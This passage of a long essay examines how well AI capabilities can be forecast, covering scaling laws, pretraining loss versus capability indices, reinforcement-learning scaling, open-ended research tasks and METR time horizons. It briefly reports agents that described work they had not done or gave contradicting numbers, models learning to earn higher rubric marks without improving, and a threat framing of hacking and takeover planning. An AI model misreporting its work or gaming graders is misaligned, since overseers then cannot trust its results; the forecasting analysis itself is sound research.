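Jason Wei and colleagues made "emergent abilities" a common term in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In their examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models did no better than chance up to some size and then improved quickly. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, tests on small models will give no warning of them.

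In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a five-digit sum with one wrong digit, which makes it a version of the ten-step task. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly.

That explains many of the jumps, but it helps a forecaster only in some cases. Someone who needs the correct sum has no use for four digits out of five, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. A forecaster who knows the steps of a task can track success on each one and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. Listing the steps in advance is easy for long addition but much harder for breaking into a well-defended computer network, and writing a test for each of those steps is harder still.

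In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some benchmarks, models scored at chance until their loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, and smoother scoring did not remove this threshold. Both teams can be right, since some jumps may come from the scoring and others from a real change in what a model has learned.

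A known threshold would be very useful for the specific claim that we can predict which dangerous ability will appear at which scale. But Du et al. found their thresholds in the scores of models that had already crossed them, and a threshold can only serve as a warning if we know where it is beforehand.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

The record of such forecasts is mixed. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed existing results and found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some other tasks, performance stayed flat and then jumped. On others it got worse as models grew, and sometimes then recovered. Lourie and colleagues say that careful scoring removes some, but not all, of this irregularity.

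A team at Apple got much better results under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and programming. Most earlier forecasts had gone in two stages, from compute to loss (or a similar measure) and from there to a score. Krajewski's team argues that this compounds the errors of both stages, so they went directly from compute to accuracy with the formula

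−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks.

If α is 0.3, for example, ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model that starts at 1% would reach 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75% with successive tenfold increases in compute. So a steady rule can produce a score that stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off.

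The ten-step task fits this formula well. The logarithm of 0.8¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of 0.8, so if success on one step follows the formula, success on the whole task does too, with A ten times as large. With α = 0.3, the whole task takes about 2,000 times as much compute as one step to reach the same success rate. A forecaster who knew A and α could predict the apparent jump years ahead.

Krajewski's team fitted the constants to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was smallest for SciQ, a set of science questions, at half a point, and largest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. A broken power law with one bend did slightly worse on average.

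These are good forecasts, and they could have failed, but the conditions were favourable. All the models in this test had the same design, mix of training text and ratio of tokens to parameters. GPT-4 used about 200 times as much compute as the largest of them, by the lower of the estimates Aschenbrenner quotes. Differences in conditions probably explain much of the contrast with Lourie's 39%, which came from a wider range of tasks and experiments.

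The team also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but people worried about a dangerous ability usually want to know when it will appear.

OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company used models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average result on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It also noted that performance on individual problems could worsen with scale even as the average improved smoothly.

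### Equal loss and unequal scores

Loss and ability may be more tightly connected than these benchmark studies suggest. Lourie and colleagues credit Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) with showing that models with equal perplexity have equal abilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or how they split text into tokens. Lourie's team calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence and assumes it in its own work.

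OpenAI and Anthropic have since published relevant figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He thinks that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan replied with the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

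Kaplan compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI created the ECI to combine many benchmarks into one number. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
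| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
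| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI used text from its own codebase. The AECI scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as released to the public.

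Within each company, though, models with nearly the same loss could score very differently. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by at most 0.002, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first.

These pairs don't refute the correspondence that Mayilvahanan's team reported, because pretraining loss describes a model before RL, while the AECI describes the finished product. o1 and o3 went through far more RL than GPT-4o, and the companies may also have changed their pretraining data from one model to the next. The correspondence suggests that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally able when pretraining ended, and that the 22 points came from what OpenAI did afterwards. To test this, the companies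 would have to publish the models' benchmark scores from before RL and say which models were pretrained on the same data.

The pairs do refute the broader claim that you can infer a finished model's abilities from its pretraining loss. Faisal quotes Kaplan's own conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. This limits its use as a warning, because someone deciding how strong a model's safeguards should be needs to know the most the model might be able to do.

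Loss is still a useful guide, though. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance. Ranking the seven 2026 Claude models by loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by AECI score, which supports Raschka's impression. The only pair out of order is Opus 5.5 and the August internal model. The internal model had the lower loss but scored 1.6 points less.

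That agreement is hard to interpret, because the later models probably benefited from better RL as well as better pretraining. The score gain for a given drop in loss also varied a lot. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, and the score rose by 6.9 points. The relationship is similarly unstable for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the company's losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and 机器之心 reports that METR found no matching acceleration in ECI scores.

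It is easy to find a convincing line in data like these. A line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which had the heavy RL of o1 and o3, gives a score of 178 at GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, close to the true score of 176.4. But a line with the same slope that starts from o3 gives 199, and there was no good reason to start from GPT-4o instead, since OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra more like o3 than like GPT-4o.

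Comparing many models at once separates the two influences better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one and fitted a formula that predicts ECI score from perplexity and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress came with no improvement in prediction.

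Ivanov's estimate covers a period when all the models in the sample had already had reasoning training, so it leaves out the gain from introducing that training. This may be why the Claude Sonnet models improved faster, gaining 10.5 AECI points in about eight months with no change in loss. Ivanov doubts that his figure applies to the leading closed models. His study is still the most informative of these comparisons, because it covers many developers and measures perplexity the same way for all of them.

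Toby Ord, the philosopher behind the scaling paradox, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and developers have been putting more emphasis on code in training. A model could therefore improve on that test more than it improves in general. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection and got similar results on each, which is some evidence against Ord's suggestion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises another concern, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the comparison between those two models, but it wouldn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

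In principle, a model can have the worst possible loss and still be highly capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to a letter that does appear in text, so its perplexity is infinite, but its other abilities could be arbitrarily strong.

### Which ability at which loss

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people had misread scaling laws. The laws describe a fall in perplexity, which matters little to users, who care about new abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor held that these abilities follow no law-like pattern. Bigger models had brought new abilities so far, but the evidence did not guarantee that this would continue.

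They also said it might stop, because if language models can do only the kinds of task that appear in their training text, more text stops helping once it contains nothing new. They leaned towards this view because language models did poorly on tests of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. They accepted that emergence would become predictable if researchers found a measure that changed smoothly, but thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AI as general as a human.

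Models have kept gaining new abilities since then. GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model when they wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 49 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A new theorem is not in the training text, although many of the techniques for proving it may be. So the simplest version of their explanation now looks doubtful, because it holds that models can only repeat kinds of work they have already seen.

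Their point about scaling alone has held up better. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Someone looking only at the loss curve in those years could reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted that abilities would plateau. This weakens the link between loss and ability, but not the case that abilities will keep growing, because they grew while the loss barely changed.

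Narayanan and Kapoor's best-supported claim was that no rule predicts which ability comes next. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. He offered no survey, and a single dated forecast that named both an ability and a loss would refute him. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 comes fairly close, but it was based on compute rather than loss, and it predicted a score on an existing programming test that smaller models could already partly pass. That is different from forecasting in 2023 that models would produce original mathematics at a loss of 0.76.

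Pachocki does forecast "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news's summary of his article. The range of losses is precise, but he doesn't name the abilities, so almost any impressive result from such a model would confirm the forecast. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the same fault in the strong scaling hypothesis. For a forecast about abilities to be as risky as the one Hoffmann's team made about Chinchilla, the forecaster would have to specify a task, a success rate, a loss and the amount of RL before anyone trained the model.

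Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism goes too far if it covers every claim about abilities. Krajewski's team named twelve tests and predicted a score for each, and any of those predictions could have been badly wrong. The specific claim is therefore reasonable when the ability already has a good test, smaller models have begun to show it, and the developer is scaling up with the same data and methods. Under those conditions, an error of a few points is realistic for predictions about models trained with several times the compute.

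Dangerous abilities often fall outside those limits. Suppose a developer wants to predict, before training a model, whether it will be able to break into a well-defended network. Smaller models may fail every time, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The developer can forecast the model's loss, but that gives at best a minimum level of ability. Planned training compute helps even less, since Kaplan says that better algorithms have made it a much poorer guide to ability than loss is. And two models with the same loss can differ in ability as much as GPT-4o and o3, depending on the training that follows. The developer has a better chance of predicting the ability by testing the separate steps of an attack, since small models may already complete some of them. Beyond that, the only reliable method is to test the model itself, after pretraining and again as RL proceeds.

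## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students. One showed the score rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the finished model used more compute on each answer. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1, which had the same pretraining loss, solved 74%.

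Both gains depend on the same kind of training. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. After many rounds, models tend to reason at greater length, check their work and abandon approaches that fail. This training requires tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests, but it doesn't require written solutions for the model to copy.

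### A curve with a ceiling

Researchers who study RL usually measure the share of problems a model solves, not its loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Throughout training, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. They scaled up RL by making more passes through the training problems.

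The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip. By comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on an older type of chip for the RL stage of its reasoning model R1-Zero. That was 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls the curve's steepness. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe. At that value, the model has made 1% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so nearly all of the improvement comes within a hundredfold range of compute.

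Pretraining curves also have a limit, the irreducible loss. Near the limit, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of compute in both formulas, but the exponents differ. In RL, doubling the compute cuts the gap to about a quarter when B is 2, whereas in pretraining it takes roughly 50 times the compute to halve the gap. Pretraining therefore improves slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute, while a single RL recipe improves quickly and then has little room left to improve.

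The fitted curve for the team's best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, which implies that the model would keep failing about 39% of attempts however long it trained. But the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and the ceiling moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the setup. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference in the final version. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

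A fitted ceiling is therefore a poor basis for arguing that RL will soon stop improving models, or that it will continue to. Continued progress requires new recipes, models or problems, and the formula can't predict when someone will find them.

The forecasts were good within a single recipe. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and the pass rate stayed close to the curve for the next 50,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate through 45,000. The curves also helped the team choose between methods, since some that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings.

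These tests were easier than the one Hoffmann's team set itself with Chinchilla. Each forecast used the earlier part of a run to predict the same run at two or three times that length, whereas Chinchilla was a separate, much larger model. An S-curve is also easy to extend once it has begun to flatten. If B is 2, a run that has reached three times C_mid has made 90% of its total gain, and doubling its length adds only about another 7% of the total. The forecasts also worked only for recipes that remained stable, and some recipes became unstable at larger scale.

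Researchers have not yet produced an RL formula as general as the Chinchilla one. Khatri and colleagues left a law combining pretraining compute, model size and RL data for later work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how best to allocate the compute used to sample a model's attempts.

### What the gains cost

A trained model can use more compute per question by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. Suppose it solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent. With n attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 attempts. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 attempts.

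Making many attempts at a problem helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's score rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when it used a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000. Programmers can run tests to check which attempts at a program work, but there may be no comparable way to choose among a thousand plausible research topics.

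Toby Ord, who described the scaling paradox in pretraining, argued in 2025 that RL scales even worse. Using OpenAI's o1 graphs, he estimated that raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% took either about 100 times as much compute per answer or about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Earlier research suggested that multiplying the compute per answer by 1,000 helps about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 100. From this, Ord concluded that matching the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next would take about a million times as much RL compute.

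There is good reason to expect RL to need a lot of compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token, but in the runs by Khatri and colleagues, a model could write over 12,000 tokens of reasoning and receive a single score for all of them.

I would not put much weight on the figure of a million, though.

Ord had to estimate his ratios from charts with no numbers on the axes, and other experiments give very different ratios. When B is 2, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes only four times the compute. This isn't the same quantity as Ord's, and adding compute this way can't take a model past its ceiling, but the difference between 4 and Ord's 10,000 suggests that the increase in RL compute needed for a given gain in ability isn't fixed.

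Ord's argument about timing is stronger. RL compute could grow very fast because it started so low. It rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Raising RL compute from 3.75% of pretraining compute, DeepSeek's level, to parity is a 27-fold increase, and a developer can make that jump only once. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted for this reason that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

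Capabilities progress had not slowed at Anthropic by October 2026, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Higher spending on RL is only one possible cause, so this doesn't show that Ord is wrong about its returns, but it does show that poor returns on one input need not slow overall progress.

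One reply to Ord is that the cost of a given result has fallen very quickly, but he is asking what it costs to reach a new level of ability. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle, by the ARC Prize Foundation's figures. This is a fall in the cost of matching an existing level of ability. Total spending can rise while the price of each task falls. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

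Another reply is that developers can transfer the gains to cheaper models through distillation, training a small model on reasoning that a larger one has generated. When DeepSeek applied RL directly to a model with 32 billion parameters, the model solved 47% of the 2024 AIME problems. The same starting model solved 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on reasoning from the much larger R1, which solved 80%. Distillation makes an ability cheap to reproduce once some model has it, but somebody still has to pay to develop that first model.

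Carlsmith's arrival premise requires AI that is possible and affordable. Falling prices and distillation make it likely that a dangerous ability would become affordable soon after it first appeared. Ord's argument is relevant to when the ability would first appear, and therefore to the claim that specifies a date.

### Tasks without an answer key

RL and repeated attempts both work best when a program can recognise success. Tasks such as choosing a strategy or judging whether a line of research is promising have no answer key. If the new abilities stay limited to tasks that a program can check, high scores in mathematics and coding are weaker evidence for the arrival premise than they seem.

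Some experiments suggest that the abilities spread. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained with RL also did well in other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. This result is encouraging for RL but less so for distillation, which usually works by imitation. The team also found that most openly available models that were strong in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other areas.

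Developers can also widen the range of tasks they can reward. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of criteria for good answers and had another model mark answers against them. RL on these marks improved a model's answers to medical questions. But the method depends on the marker's judgement, and a model can learn to get higher marks without getting better at the task.

In November 2026, METR tested judgement more directly by adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and in another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed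 evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

The same report contains evidence of progress. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a basic standard and still offer METR's researchers nothing they would use. The philosophy result is also hard to interpret, because people disagree about which philosophical arguments are good.

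Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They think this gap matters especially for forecasts in which AI automates AI research, because most tests of that possibility use checkable tasks.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes an earlier, more open-ended test by Kapoor's team. The team took the research questions from two papers that computer scientists had submitted to a leading conference. It gave a system running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing per question to do the research and write a paper. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The original researchers gave the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

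The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a credible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. Some experts who commented on the test thought tighter controls around the model would fix some of these problems.

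Other tests have found similar weaknesses. Nine AI agents in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, on questions from scientists at US national laboratories. No follow-up met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A program could catch many of these failures, so developers could train against them. It is less clear what they could reward to stop an agent from committing to a hypothesis too early.

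A checker isn't always enough, either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Performance gains are easy to measure, so the difficulty probably lay in finding a good idea among many when each test was slow and expensive.

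This evidence supports the existence of a gap, but not yet the claim that it is growing. Showing growth would require running both kinds of test on several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests but have only first results so far, and METR's ratings of evaluation design rose over the year. The two kinds of progress also lack a common unit, so there is no obvious way to compare a doubling in task length with a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar.

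*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) comes closer to measuring a trend. It compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into task lengths to get the benchmark figures.

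If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about five doublings. That is about 20 months at one doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. A lag of that size would push back the predicted dates but barely weaken the claim that AI will eventually reach the predicted capabilities. A widening gap would cause a longer delay, and four months of data are too few to show whether the gap is constant or widening.

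OpenAI's figures also show that whether work is checkable doesn't by itself determine how well the company's agents do it. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Coding is the standard example of checkable work, so something else, such as the complexity of OpenAI's existing software, must explain part of the failure.

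The best evidence that the gains matter in real research comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also doesn't show that the models have good judgement, since researchers may work much faster when AI does the checkable parts and leaves the decisions to them. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

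Dangerous abilities also differ in how easy they are to check. Hacking is among the easiest, because an intrusion either works or doesn't, and developers can simulate as many networks as their budgets allow. Persuasion is harder, because people have to react to each attempt. A plan to gain power over several years is harder still, because it gives little reliable feedback before it succeeds or fails. So even if models remain poor at open-ended work, RL could make them very good at breaking into computers long before they could plan a takeover by themselves.

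## Capability measured against the calendar

A scaling law has no dates in it. It gives the loss for a certain amount of compute, whether a developer spends that compute this year or in 2040. To turn it into a trend over time, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the inputs grow. If loss follows the Chinchilla formula, L = E + K C^(−k), then

dL/dt = −k (L − E) g,

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute. The scaling law supplies k and the reducible loss, L − E. Budgets, chip supplies and researchers' ideas determine g.

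For Chinchilla, k is about 0.178 and the reducible loss is about 0.16. If compute grows fourfold a year, g is 1.39 and the loss falls at a rate of about 0.04 a year. If better algorithms also triple the value of each operation every year, the rate is about 0.07.

If g is constant, the loss falls more and more slowly, because L − E shrinks. So a curve of loss against the date can steepen only if inputs or methods start to improve faster, the scaling law has a bend, or the measurement changes.

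Researchers have no agreed formula of this kind for abilities, so they usually fit curves of ability against release date. The two measures they use most are METR's time horizon and the ECI.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires because they don't know the project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Understanding AI describes one task that takes human programmers about eight hours and involves writing custom code for graphics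 chips without breaking what a program already does.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/α). If α is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

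The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon averages over very uneven results. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

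### From seven months to 3.6

METR first published the trend in March 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recount. The best model at the time had a horizon of a little under an hour. Reaching a working month of 160 hours from there takes about seven and a half doublings, or a little over four years at seven months each. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and at that pace the same doublings take a little over two years.

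The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons it is calculated from. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

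The newest points are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about twelve times the lower, a difference of about two years of progress at the original pace. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. Its success rate fell to half only among the longest ones, where METR had few tasks and often had to guess the human time, so a few successes or failures there can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

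Better performance on short tasks can also lower the estimate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that if you edit the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The longer tasks that METR added in November should help for a while. But timing one person on a month-long task costs a month of a professional's pay, and if the models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, such tasks may become too easy for the models before METR has timed people on many of them.

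### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI depends less on any single set of tasks, because it merges about 50 benchmarks of very different difficulty. For each model m and benchmark b, Epoch AI assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. It then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link them. Finally, Epoch stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

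Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at the recent rate. The later Claude Fable 5.2 scores 9.5 points higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's internal version of the index.

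### A test of whether progress accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test of whether these trends have changed slope. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark in which models get five attempts and no outside tools.

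| Curve | Score y at time t | Implied progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | One change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
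| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

Because Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizon first, a straight line for that measure already means exponential growth in minutes.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which meant fitting each curve to the early part of a series, measuring the error over the following six months, then adding the next data point to the early part and repeating. For the ECI, the earliest window ended in June 2024. Epoch also prepared the data in four different ways, for instance by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and checked whether leaving out a few points changed which curve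 predicted best.

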